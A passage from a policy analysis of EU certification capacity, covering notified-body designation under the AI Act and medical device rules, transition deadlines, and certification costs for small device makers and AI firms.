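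Hiring more assessors would not fix this, because a manufacturer that doesn't know what its notified body expects will keep sending incomplete files that a larger staff would still have to send back. The ranking is a judgement, though, because the evidence that predictability matters comes mostly from complaints, whereas headcount and scope are easier to count.

The Commission has not decided whether there is enough capacity for diagnostics, though the headline figures look good. Seventeen of the 19 IVDR bodies accept new customers. In February 2026, applications exceeded certificates by 1,100, or about 16 months of work at the previous year's pace.

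However, much of the demand may not have arrived yet. Class D tests, the highest-risk class, made up 35% of IVDR applications. Class B and C tests now also need a notified body, but class C has until the end of 2028 and class B until the end of 2029. Ten of the 19 bodies said fewer than a quarter of their customers with old certificates had finished moving to the IVDR. This figure excludes the many manufacturers of class B and C tests that never had an old certificate. Only 7% of notified bodies' staff work solely on diagnostics, though another 19% divide their time between diagnostics and other devices.

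Class D tests can face a second queue because EU reference laboratories have to check the performance of certain types, such as hepatitis tests. Applications submitted between October 2024 and February 2026 covered 357 devices of these types. Notified bodies reported that, by the end of that period, the laboratories had scheduled or completed checks for 81 devices.

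## Whether there will be enough notified bodies for AI

There were too few notified bodies for medical devices partly because every body needed a new designation before it could work under the new law. The AI Act also requires new designations. Authorities have to designate bodies for biometric systems before December 2027 and for medical AI before August 2028, and their preparations are late. Makers of medical AI may avoid a long stoppage if their existing notified bodies can keep working while authorities process the bodies' applications, but the law is unclear on whether they can. Biometric firms do not have this option because they have no existing notified bodies.

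### Which countries can designate anyone

Member states had to appoint a notifying authority by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline.

Little official information is available. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page lists national contact points for market surveillance but not notifying authorities. In April 2026 it listed a contact point for eight of the 27 member states, and three of those still needed a final national decision. The list was also out of date, with no entry for Denmark even though the Danish law appointing the country's authorities took effect in August 2025.

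The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, keeps a fuller but unofficial overview. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine countries that had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Its country entries give this picture for notifying authorities alone:

| Notifying authority, June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Appointed (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
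| Proposed, not final (11) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Not identified (7) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece, Portugal |

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dated 22 July, has since settled which German authorities are responsible for the AI Act. The law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. At least ten countries should therefore now have a notifying authority.

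Appointing an authority doesn't mean that it can process applications. When the German law passed its final parliamentary stage, TÜV-Verband called for effective notification procedures to be set up quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). This suggests that the procedures were not yet in place. The German chambers of commerce had warned in April that authorities might not name assessment bodies in time, and their umbrella organisation, DIHK (2026), expected delays for both regulated products and biometric systems.

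The number of bodies that have applied or succeeded is harder to find. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission must publish a list of the bodies designated under the AI Act and the activities they may carry out. That list doesn't have to include applicants, so outsiders can't see how many bodies are waiting for a decision.

The limited evidence suggests few designations so far, if any. Team-NB expected the designation procedures to open only in early 2027. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that would designate bodies for medical AI. These complaints come from people with an interest in faster designation, and they don't establish how many bodies have been designated.

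Countries that have an authority don't obviously need to wait until 2027. The EU rules on designation have applied since August 2025, and the list of codes that defines each designation has been law since July 2026. In giving its date, Team-NB assumes that implementing acts have to come first.

### From application to designation

The AI Act's ordinary procedure has fewer steps than the one for devices. A body applies to the notifying authority with an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, with documents that prove its competence (European Union, 2024). The authority checks the body's independence, staff and procedures and, if satisfied, notifies the Commission and the other member states. The European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024) requires this notice to specify the types of AI system and the assessment procedures involved. The Commission and the other member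 states then have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it does not.

A joint team of experts from other countries examines bodies seeking designation for devices, but not those seeking it for AI. Omitting this step may save little time, because the joint team took no part in the slowest steps of device designation.

Lawmakers tried to make the process even faster for bodies that already certify products. The amended Article 28, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, provides for a single application and a unified assessment covering both the AI Act and the product law. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once for AI. The authority that designated it under product law handles the application, unless the member state has chosen a different one for AI.

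But this shortcut exists only if the product law also sets up a combined procedure. Lawmakers wrote the MDR seven years before the AI Act, and its original text provides only for designation as a device body. Recital 17, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, names the MDR and IVDR as examples of laws whose notified bodies could benefit, but both regulations have to set up the procedure first.

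The device reform now before Parliament and the Council could add such a shortcut. But if the reform also moves devices to Section B of Annex I, as the Commission proposed, the shortcut will be unnecessary.

The unified assessment might not be very short either, because it has to build on the product law's existing designation procedure, and the latest bodies to complete the MDR's procedure needed about two years. A device body may be designated sooner through an ordinary AI application, where the amended law lets it reuse documents from its existing designations to "support and expedite" the process.

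### What a designation covers

A body applies for particular codes, and its designation covers only the AI systems that match them. The new Annex XIV has 22 codes in three groups.

| Group | Number | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 11 | One code for each remaining product law in Section A of Annex I, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices |
| Biometric | 3 | Remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition |
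| Technology | 8 | Rule-based systems; five kinds of machine learning, such as systems that process images or text; generative AI; emerging technologies |

A notified body combines a product or biometric code with one or more technology codes. To assess the software that marks tumours on X-rays, it would need the MDR code and the code for machine learning on images. If the manufacturer added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the body would probably need the generative AI code too. It must also hold the MDR's own codes for that type of device.

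This protects patients from assessors who understand medical devices but not the AI in them. It also leaves manufacturers fewer notified bodies to choose from, because a body may lack the AI codes a product needs.

The code for emerging technologies includes AI agents, so an authority may have to judge a body's competence in methods that have almost never been certified. The Commission can revise the list by delegated act, but AI products can change a lot before a revision takes effect.

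### What device bodies may do in the meantime

Article 43(3) lets bodies designated under a product law assess the AI in products covered by that law before being designated under the AI Act. This permission could prevent most of the disruption that Team-NB fears, but some bodies may not meet its condition, and it is uncertain when the permission ends.

The condition is that an authority has already checked, as part of the existing designation, whether the body complies with four paragraphs of Article 31. Two concern independence from the firms it assesses, which device bodies have had to prove anyway. The other two concern competence, including having enough staff who know the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements. Authorities that designated device bodies in 2019 or 2022 can't have tested the bodies' knowledge of a law adopted in 2024. Whether a body's record with medical software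 counts as sufficient proof may depend on how strict the authority is.

A bigger problem is that these bodies' temporary power may end before any manufacturer has to comply. Article 43(3) requires the bodies to apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, but it doesn't set an end date for the power. Recital 18 describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would be until 27 January 2028. The AI rules for medical devices start about six months later, on 2 August 2028.

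There are good reasons to think that a device body that applies on time is allowed to continue if it is still waiting for an answer in February 2028. The article is binding, unlike the recital. The deadline would also have little purpose if bodies that had applied lost their power at the same time as those that had not.

The recital is a better argument than Annex XIV that the temporary power ends, because courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles and this one gives a definite period. Under the introduction to Annex XIV, only bodies designated under the AI Act may assess AI systems, and an annex, unlike a recital, is part of the law. But taken literally, that sentence would have cancelled the temporary power from the day it began, so it makes more sense as the general rule to which Article 43(3) is an exception.

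Letting the body continue seems the better interpretation. But if a manufacturer relies on it and a court later disagrees, the manufacturer's certificate might be invalid. The amendment also has no rule for assessments that are unfinished when the power ends.

Under the recital's version, the power is already nearly useless for a typical device, because assessments usually take 13 to 18 months. A 13-month assessment would have to start by 27 December 2026 to finish before the power expired, and an 18-month assessment would have had to start on the day the Digital Omnibus took effect.

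The European Commission plans to write guidelines on the competences and designation of notified bodies under the AI Act. A paragraph in them on pending applications would help, especially if the Commission published it before manufacturers sign contracts in 2027. Guidelines can't bind a court, but national authorities would probably follow them.

Under the article's version, bodies can keep working as long as they apply by 28 January 2028, so they have little reason to apply early. Authorities could then receive most of the applications within a few weeks of each other.

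### Counting back from August 2028

A manufacturer whose assessment takes 18 months has to sign a contract with its notified body by 2 February 2027 to have a certificate by 2 August 2028. If the assessment takes 13 months, the manufacturer has until 2 July 2027 to sign.

Suppose authorities open their procedures on 1 January 2027, the earliest date consistent with Team-NB's expectation. That leaves 19 months to both designate the body and assess the product. Subtracting the usual assessment time leaves one to six months for designation.

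| Starting on 1 January 2027 | Body can start work | Certificate after 13 to 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Existing body uses its temporary power | January 2027 | February to July 2028 |
| Designation takes 6 months | July 2027 | August 2028 to January 2029 |
| Designation takes 12 months | January 2028 | February to July 2029 |
| Designation takes 745 days, as it recently did under the MDR | January 2029 | February to July 2030 |

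A typical product would be certified in time only under the temporary power. Even then, its certificate would come after 27 January 2028, so the manufacturer would depend on the interpretation that lets bodies with pending applications continue. If designation takes six months, a product would be certified in time only if its assessment is as short as 13 months.

These dates may be too pessimistic for some products. The usual assessment times are for a whole device, but software that already has an MDR certificate mainly needs a review of its AI. Manufacturers also cause much of the delay, so a notified body designated around the end of 2027 might just finish by the following August if it received a complete file.

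Late AI standards work in the opposite direction, and so does the rush of legacy devices before their own deadlines.

For medical AI to pass through without a serious queue, most of the following would have to happen:

- Countries that are home to device bodies have working notifying authorities by early 2027.
- Those authorities accept existing device designations as evidence of competence in AI.
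- Bodies with pending applications may continue after January 2028, or authorities designate them within about six months.
- Manufacturers sign contracts in the first half of 2027 and send complete files, even though most AI standards will still be drafts.

Each of these is possible, but it would be surprising if they all happened on time in every country.

The damage would be more limited than in the device transition. Because existing systems are exempt, hospitals would keep the X-ray software they have, while new products and major updates waited for certification. That could still hurt patients if a delayed update finds tumours that the old version misses.

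### Biometric systems and the AI Office

Biometric systems have an earlier deadline, 2 December 2027, and the temporary power doesn't cover them. That power applies to AI in products that notified bodies already assess under other laws, which generally don't cover stand-alone face recognition software. Providers of such software need a notified body with a full AI Act designation unless standards or common specifications for the AI requirements are ready in time.

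If authorities open their procedures in January 2027, they have 11 months to designate a body, and that body has to assess the system within the same period. Assessment times for medical devices may be a poor guide because a face recognition firm has no clinical evidence to review. But even a six-month assessment would leave only five months for designation. Biometric firms look more likely than medical AI firms to have no assessor when their rules start, although most of the debate is about medical AI.

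Market surveillance authorities assess AI systems for police, immigration and asylum use. Zenner (2024) dated this duty to 2 August 2026 in a list of member states' tasks under the original Act. A country that has not chosen its market surveillance authorities therefore has no assessor for these systems.

The AI Office's new role doesn't solve the problem. It covers systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, but the amendment excludes AI in regulated products. Among the remaining systems, only biometric ones can need a notified body, so the role will mostly concern those, such as an emotion recognition system that a large developer builds on its own model.

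The AI Office will be responsible for assessments that only notified bodies designated under the AI Act can carry out. If there are no such bodies by December 2027, nobody will be able to do these assessments. The Commission may also dismiss a body immediately for poor work, and the amendment has no provision for a provider whose assessment is half finished when that happens.

Delegation makes sense given the Office's other duties. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the EU gained powers to demand access to the most advanced models. The national authorities are at least discussing assessment before sale, which was on the agenda when they met as the AI Board on 17 September, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

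### Who would do the assessing

Designated bodies still need qualified assessors. The staff figures for device bodies don't show how many assessors understand machine learning. An assessor needs some medical and statistical knowledge to judge whether a set of training images represents a hospital's patients. People with both can probably earn more by building medical AI than by checking it.

Notified bodies will also need cybersecurity staff for the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires an outside assessment for some digital products. Under the text adopted in 2024, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the rules for biometric AI. Assessments under both laws require people who can find weaknesses in software. Because the dates are so close, competition for these people should be strongest for biometric systems.

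Medical AI is less exposed to the demand for security testers created by the Cyber Resilience Act. A security tester can check whether an attacker could tamper with X-ray software, but usually can't tell whether the software misses more tumours in women than in men. People who can judge that would be scarce even without the Act.

AI tools may save some labour. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* reports on a conference panel about how notified bodies and manufacturers use AI. A program that finds missing documents before a manufacturer submits its file could prevent some of the repeated requests that slow device reviews. An assessor would still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

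The best reply to the pessimists is that medical device notified bodies already assess AI. They have to review the safety and clinical evidence of new diagnostic software whether or not the AI Act applies. Team-NB, an association of these bodies, points out that the AI review will be part of that same assessment, and that moving devices to Section B would not have changed what developers have to do. Its main complaint is therefore about the new designation, and it doesn't claim that its members are unable to assess AI.

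This reply is persuasive for bodies with a long record in medical software, but less so for others. The AI Act also goes further than the MDR on matters such as bias and human oversight, so even experienced bodies will need new expertise.

But the device transition also suggests that experience doesn't guarantee a quick designation. Most MDR bodies had already certified devices under the old directives, and designation still took nearly three years on average. After the PIP scandal, authorities had good reason to examine these bodies from scratch, but they have less reason to do so for a device body they examined within the past few years. If they check only its competence in AI, designation could take months, but if they repeat the whole examination, many bodies will still be waiting in August 2028.

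## What certification did to small device makers and may do to small AI firms

Even when a notified body can take a new customer, a small firm may not be able to afford the assessment. Complaints about what the MDR and IVDR did to device makers often mix four outcomes: firms closing, leaving the EU market, dropping products, and launching new products elsewhere first. There is a fair amount of evidence on dropped products, less on delayed launches, and almost none on closures.

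### Firms that closed or left

Nobody has counted the device makers that closed because of the new rules. The European Commission's evaluation had no complete figure for the number of firms on the market, and surveys can't reach firms that have closed.

The available totals show no collapse. The European Commission's *Cost savings* (2025), a paper that accompanied its proposal to simplify the device rules, reports over 38,000 manufacturers in Europe, 90% of them small or medium-sized. The evaluation found that sales of medical devices grew by an average of 6% a year over the past decade, and sales of diagnostics by 4.3%. But the count of firms comes from MedTech Europe, not from a public register, and new firms can offset the loss of old ones in the total. A few large companies could also account for most of the growth in sales.

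EUDAMED, the EU's device database, should eventually provide a better check. Manufacturers have had to use its modules for registering firms and devices since 28 May 2026. The database can show how many firms leave from now on, but many that gave up earlier may never have registered.

The main evidence on firms leaving the EU comes from a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which included a survey between December 2023 and February 2024. According to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), 24% of respondents had "ceased production of devices for the EU market" because of the two regulations. RAPS also says that 17% of companies had stopped producing devices entirely, but doesn't explain the difference between the two figures.

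Neither figure works as an exit rate. The quoted wording could describe a firm that left the EU or one that stopped making a few devices for it. The survey's 470 respondents included notified bodies, consultants and health institutions, so only some were device makers. A firm that had left the EU would also have had little reason to answer questions about its rules.

In a newer survey, only six of 213 companies sold products solely outside the EU, and some of those six may never have sold any inside it. Three of the 49 diagnostics makers said they would not move to the IVDR. The Austrian National Public Health Institute, which also surveyed notified bodies for the Commission, questioned manufacturers and the EU representatives of foreign ones in early 2026. Of the companies whose answers it used, 76% had fewer than 250 employees. It couldn't calculate a response rate because the link had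 spread through authorities, trade associations and social media.

### Products that disappeared

Many more firms have dropped products. In the Austrian survey, 73 of 152 medical device makers (48%) had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021. Among makers of diagnostics, 30 of 49 (61%) had done so since 2022.

The survey also asked why, and firms could give several reasons. Of the 73 device makers, 46 said that a product's revenue didn't justify the cost of getting it reapproved under the MDR, and 37 mentioned low sales. But 16 said they were replacing devices with newer ones, and 14 had products at the end of their life cycle. The diagnostics makers mostly mentioned low sales and newer products. None chose the cost of reapproval, which is odd given how many device makers did.

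Companies drop products all the time, and nobody knows how many would have done so in a normal four or five years. A firm with a thousand products counts as having stopped supply if it drops one. The 48% figure therefore shows that withdrawals are common, and the reasons firms gave suggest that certification costs caused many of them, but the survey can't show how many products Europe lost because of the MDR.

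The higher and better-known figure comes from EY's survey, in which 57% of firms had reduced their portfolios. RAPS reports that 69% of large companies had done so, but only 13% of small and medium-sized ones. If the 57% combines those two groups, about four in five of the firms surveyed must have been large. In an industry where nine in ten firms are small or medium-sized, the same rates would mean that only about 19% of all firms had reduced their portfolios.

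That estimate is probably too low. Three-quarters of the device makers in the Austrian survey had fewer than 250 employees, and almost half of all respondents had dropped something from their portfolios. The two surveys used different questions and covered different firms, so the true share could be well above or below either result. The claim that "over half of firms" cut their portfolios is safe only for EY's respondents.

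The Austrian institute's earlier surveys of firms don't give a reliable trend either. The number of responding companies fell from 658 to 254 to 213 over three rounds, and only 57% of those in the last round said they had taken part before. If firms stopped responding because they had closed or left, the later rounds would make the industry look healthier than it is.

Manufacturers' notices to authorities partly show how much harm the withdrawals do. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they interrupt or end the supply of a device if this could seriously harm patients or public health. The European Commission's evaluation counted 40 notices, about a third of them for devices with no alternative. That is few compared with the withdrawals reported in the surveys, which suggests that most dropped products had substitutes. But the duty began more than three years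 after the MDR started to apply, and manufacturers decide whether a withdrawal is dangerous enough to report.

The evidence from hospitals is worse. The evaluation reports that almost 60% of healthcare professionals had faced device shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages in their hospitals. Some of these shortages will have come from supply chain problems after the pandemic, and the figures don't separate them from shortages caused by manufacturers withdrawing products over certification.

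### Devices for children and rare diseases

Withdrawals can do the most harm when they involve orphan devices, which treat or diagnose conditions affecting no more than 12,000 people in the EU a year. Makers of these devices also have the most trouble recovering the cost of a certificate because they sell so few.

In the summer of 2025, the industry groups BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH surveyed manufacturers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In their report, *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation, competitiveness* (2025), 14 of the 22 companies that had ever made orphan devices said they had discontinued some because of the two regulations. The groups didn't pick the firms at random, and even a random sample this small would have a margin of error running from about 43% to 80%. MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, which the Commission cites, found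 that 52% of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices to the MDR and 29% planned to move none.

The Austrian survey found less of this. Only five of the 73 firms that had dropped devices said any were for rare or niche uses. The results are compatible, because few companies make such devices, and a small number of withdrawals could still leave some patients without any device.

Surveys of manufacturers also miss the tests that hospitals make for themselves. Vermeersch, Van Aelst and Dequeker (2021), a peer-reviewed study cited in the evaluation, found that about half of the diagnostic tests at a large Belgian university hospital were made in-house, and that 70% of those had no commercial alternative. The IVDR sets conditions for such tests, and laboratories complain about the paperwork. If a laboratory gives up a test for a rare disease, patients lose it, but surveys of company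 portfolios don't record the loss.

The evidence on children's devices is mostly testimony. Clinicians and patient groups report supply problems with implants in unusual sizes, and the BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, wants cheaper assessments for paediatric and orphan devices. The Commission's surveys didn't directly measure the costs of niche devices. The makers' complaint about these costs is plausible given how certification costs work, but nobody has shown how many children's devices have disappeared.

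### New products launched elsewhere

Industry surveys suggest that Europe is losing its old advantage of getting new devices early. Citeline's *Study* reports results from MedTech Europe's 2024 survey on how many manufacturers choose the EU for their first launch:

| Fall in firms choosing the EU first | Large firms | Small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 33% | 19% |
| Diagnostics | 40% | 12% |

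Large firms have moved their launches more than small ones. Moving may be easier for large firms because many already have staff and distributors in the United States, while a small European firm may know only its home market. A small firm that launches in the EU first may therefore do so for lack of a better option.

The German-led survey gives a larger figure, with 40% of its 245 manufacturers saying they no longer launch innovations in the EU because of the MDR or IVDR. Slightly more than half of these, or a little over a fifth of all respondents, launch them in other markets instead, most often the United States. The rest of the 40% seem to have put their new products on hold. The industry groups say they wanted evidence to support revising the rules, so manufacturers angry about the MDR had an obvious reason to respond. The survey report gives no response rate.

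Patent data can help check whether firms are inventing less. In the German-led survey, 22% of respondents reported fewer patent applications since the new rules, and 4% reported more. But the European Commission's evaluation found that patents granted for medical devices rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024, and applications by 19%. Invention overall doesn't seem to have collapsed, though patents don't show where a company sells its products first. The growth could also come mostly from large companies while small ones cut back.

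New products still reach the EU. By October 2025, the MDR certificates held by firms in the Austrian survey covered 49,671 devices, counted by catalogue number, and 3,121 of these (6%) had never had a CE marking before. The firms described only 16 of those 3,121 as truly novel. There is no comparable figure from before 2017, so 16 could be a sharp fall or normal for an industry that mostly makes small improvements.

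### Why a small firm pays more per sale

Most of the cost of certification doesn't depend on how many units a firm sells. A manufacturer has to evaluate the clinical evidence, write the technical documentation and pay the notified body before the first sale. It then pays for regular surveillance even in a year when it sells almost nothing.

For a high-risk device, such as X-ray software in class III, the manufacturer needs one certificate for its quality management system and another for the product. The table shows the total cost of both over five years, based on median costs from the Austrian institute's 2026 survey. For comparison, it also shows the total based on average costs from the Commission's evaluation, which come from the previous round of that survey and from notified bodies.

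| Cost over five years | Austrian survey, medians | Evaluation, averages |
|---|---|---|
| First quality management certificate | €50,000 | €642,000 |
| First product certificate | €100,000 | €617,000 |
| Five years of upkeep for both | €300,000 | €609,000 |
| Total | €450,000 | €1,868,000 |
| Part paid to the notified body | €294,000 | €319,000 |

The two sources nearly agree on what the notified body charges. The gap comes from the firm's own costs, such as staff, testing and documentation, which are harder to define. Some respondents may have included years of clinical work, while others may have counted only the time spent on the application. A few very expensive certificates can also distort an average. In the evaluation, a first quality management certificate for diagnostics cost an average of €1.2 million across five firms. Without one certificate that cost €5.5 million, the average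 was about €132,000.

The medians are a better guide for a small firm, although they come from different groups of respondents and don't strictly add up to the cost of any real product. At €450,000 over five years, the cost is €90,000 a year:

| Annual sales of the product | Certification cost as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| €200,000 | 45% |
| €1 million | 9% |
| €20 million | 0.45% |

Certification is a minor expense for a device with €20 million in annual sales, but one with €200,000 probably isn't worth selling unless hospitals will pay a much higher price. This is why so many firms dropped devices with low sales, and why orphan devices are vulnerable even when a large company makes them.

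A firm with several products can also spread the cost of its quality management system. If ten similar devices shared one system at no extra cost, the five-year total would fall from €450,000 to €270,000 per device. The actual saving would be smaller, because a larger system costs more to run and audit. The evaluation found that large manufacturers paid 165% more than small and medium-sized ones for their latest quality management certificate, which is still a smaller share of sales if the large firm sells 20 times as much.

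The Commission admits that its data didn't allow a proper comparison of costs in proportion to firm size, so the claim that small firms suffer most rests on indirect calculations and on what firms say. Staffing figures from the evaluation's survey are consistent with that claim. Small and medium-sized firms had the equivalent of 20 full-time employees working on compliance, on average, compared with 167 at large companies. Small and medium-sized firms are usually defined as having fewer than 250 employees, so 20 people would be at least 8% of the workforce.

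Waiting for certification also costs money. In the Austrian survey, 54% of the device makers that answered said it took more than 18 months from signing a contract to obtain both certificates. A large firm can rely on income from its other products while it waits, but a start-up with a single device has to pay its staff without any EU sales.

This may also explain why large firms report more cuts to their portfolios although the burden falls hardest on small ones. A company with 500 products can drop 50 and stay in business, but a company with one product has to pay for certification or leave the market, and surveys usually miss the companies that leave.

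More cuts may follow. In October 2025, 38% of device makers in the Austrian survey had certified at most a tenth of the products they planned to move to the MDR. Some of them will reconsider the cost as the final deadlines approach.

### What the Commission expected AI compliance to cost

The Commission's estimate for AI was far lower. When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it expected the requirements to cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value.

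These figures are based on the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), by Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They estimated how long each task would take and multiplied this by the cost of labour, which gave a total of about €29,000 per system for the main requirements. The Commission reached a much lower figure because it left out work it expected firms to do anyway and treated human oversight as a cost for the organisations that use the system.

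The cost per system also excludes the quality management system. The same study estimated that a firm starting from scratch would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with one product would therefore spend more on quality management than on the AI itself.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study in 2021 to argue that a small firm with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that the quality management figure applied only to firms without a quality management system. That correction is fair for a maker of X-ray software, which already has one for its device certificate. It matters much less for a young company that sells CV-screening software, which would have to set one up from scratch.

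On the study's lower estimate, that company would pay about €550,000 over five years for quality management alone. This is probably too high for a firm of ten people, because the Act requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the provider's size. But even a fifth of the amount, €110,000, is much more than one would expect from the Commission's headline figure.

Compliance adds proportionally more to the cost of a system built for less than the assumed €170,000. If a small team builds a hiring tool on another company's language model for €20,000, €7,000 of compliance work equals 35% of the development cost. The Commission's assumption that firms would do much of this work anyway is reasonable for testing accuracy, because firms want their products to work. It is less convincing for detailed record-keeping or for testing whether the tool treats older applicants unfairly.

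The estimate for verification looks especially low for AI that needs a notified body. In the Austrian survey, the median notified body fee for a first product certificate under the MDR was €50,000, about seven times the Commission's upper figure for AI. An AI review should cost less, since a device review covers clinical evidence among other things, but even a fifth of the device fee would be €10,000, and a lack of standards could raise it.

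The Commission made its estimates before lawmakers settled the final text and before anyone had written a standard. They are best read as the cost of adding one more system at a well-organised company, and are little help in predicting what a start-up would spend on its first.

### Relief for small and mid-sized AI firms

According to the European Commission's evaluation, the device regulations mostly hold small firms to the same rules as large ones, with similar costs. From the start, the AI Act gave small firms some relief, and the Digital Omnibus extended it, partly to "small mid-caps", a category for companies with up to 750 employees.

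The first kind of relief is a simplified form for technical documentation, which the Commission designs and notified bodies have to accept. The form could save a small provider weeks of writing and reduce its need for consultants, but it can't save much on the evidence that goes into it. A company that makes a hiring tool, for example, still has to test it for bias, and for many products the testing will cost more than the writing.

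Simplified quality management could be worth more, because the quality management system is the largest fixed cost. The original Act let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, meet some parts of the requirement in a simpler way. The Commission's Omnibus proposal extended this option to all small and medium-sized firms. How much they save depends on which parts they may simplify and how authorities judge the result. A firm that doesn't know what authorities will accept may build the full system to be safe, as some device makers probably did when the guidance was vague.

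The third measure limits fines for small firms. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is normally the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but for small firms it is the lower of the two. A start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €60,000 instead of €15 million. The Omnibus extends this protection to small mid-caps, so one with €100 million in turnover risks at most €3 million.

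The cap could matter a great deal to investors, who might otherwise worry that one mistake would destroy the company. But it does not reduce the ordinary cost of compliance, and it weakens the incentive to comply.

Extending relief to larger companies, which BEUC opposed, also has a drawback for the smallest ones. If a firm with 700 employees gets the same simplified form as a start-up, the start-up's costs don't rise, but the start-up loses some of its help in competing with larger firms.

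### Where small AI firms differ

A company that assesses its own CV-screening tool pays no notified body fees. The saving depends on which estimate of device costs is more accurate. In the Austrian medians, those fees make up about 65% of the five-year total, so self-assessment would remove most of the cost. In the evaluation's averages they make up only 17%, and most of the cost is the firm's own work. A small AI firm would still have to do some of that work, although it has no clinical evidence to collect.

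Self-assessment also lets the hiring firm start selling on the day it finishes its documentation, so it doesn't need investors to cover an 18-month wait without EU revenue.

The exemption for existing systems may make an even bigger difference. Device makers dropped many existing products because they had to pay to have them approved again. AI firms don't have to pay for this with exempt tools, so a similar wave of withdrawals is unlikely when the rules take effect. Firms are more likely to withdraw products later and one at a time, when they plan a major update and decide that EU sales won't cover the cost of the assessment.

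Software changes quickly, so that decision may recur often. Of the 1,319 MDR applications in the Austrian survey, 779 were for changes to existing certificates. An AI firm that assesses itself doesn't have to file such applications, but it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a start-up builds its tool on another company's language model, and that company replaces the model every year, the start-up has to test each replacement, however many customers it has.

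Part of this work would happen without the AI Act. Banks and large employers that buy software from an unknown start-up often ask for security certificates, test results and answers to a long questionnaire. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. A firm that already serves such customers has less new work, and one good technical file might replace many questionnaires.

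But customers who want proof can also reduce the savings from self-assessment. They may trust a declaration signed by a famous company more than the same declaration from a start-up. A maker of medical software can answer such doubts with a certificate from a notified body, but the AI Act offers no such certificate for hiring software, so its maker may end up paying for a private audit that has no legal effect.

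Delayed launches seem the most likely of the four outcomes for AI. An online service can easily open to American customers while blocking European ones, then let them in later. A device maker that leaves the EU has to give up certificates and distributors that took years to acquire. Small AI firms may therefore stay away more readily than device makers did, but they should also find it easier to come back.

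Start-ups that make medical AI get the fewest of these advantages. They pay notified body fees and wait for certificates like any other device maker, and their notified body will have to review the AI as well. At the median costs above, a firm making class III software with sales of €1 million a year already spends about 9% of its revenue on certification. If the AI review added a fifth to that cost, the share would rise to almost 11%. For a competitor with sales of €20 million, the same increase would be about 0.1% of revenue.

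## Whether postponing the deadlines worked

Between 2020 and 2024 the EU passed four laws that gave device makers more time, and in 2026 it gave AI providers more time too. Four questions help in judging whether a remedy of this kind works:

- Did products that patients need stay on sale?
- Did notified bodies issue more certificates?
- Did manufacturers apply earlier than they otherwise would have?
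- Did devices stay as safe as before?

A useful extension has to get firms to apply earlier even though it moves the final deadline back, because notified bodies can't clear a queue if every firm joins it in the last few months. But the extra time that keeps a product on sale can also give its manufacturer less reason to hurry.

### Four extensions in four years

The first extension came in April 2020, a month before the MDR was due to apply, when Regulation 2020/561 moved its start to 26 May 2021 because of the pandemic. This let manufacturers start later but gave them no more time to finish. The end of the transition stayed at 26 May 2024, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *transitional provisions for certain medical devices and in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2023), the third of the four laws.

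Regulation 2022/112 did the reverse for diagnostics, keeping the IVDR's start in May 2022 but postponing the end dates, which it staggered by risk class. Without this change, makers of most tests would have needed a notified body's certificate at once, when very few bodies could issue one. According to the law firm Cooley (2022), the conditions for using the later dates included following the IVDR's rules on monitoring and registration. Manufacturers did not have to apply to a notified body by a set date.

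By early 2023, the MDR's own deadline was at risk of being missed. *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (Huntington, 2023) reported an estimate that about 23,000 certificates for devices and 1,500 for diagnostics had not yet moved to the new rules. The health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, blamed the pandemic, shortages of raw materials after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and low capacity at notified bodies. The preamble of the law postponing the deadline added a cause she had left out, that many manufacturers, especially small ones, were not ready.

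Parliament passed the Commission's text unchanged by 537 votes to 3, according to Parltrack, and Regulation 2023/607 took effect on 20 March 2023. To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to set up an MDR quality management system and apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, then sign a contract by 26 September. If a certificate had already expired, the law revived it only if the manufacturer had signed with a notified body before the expiry date or a national authority had granted an exception, so it favoured firms that had already acted.

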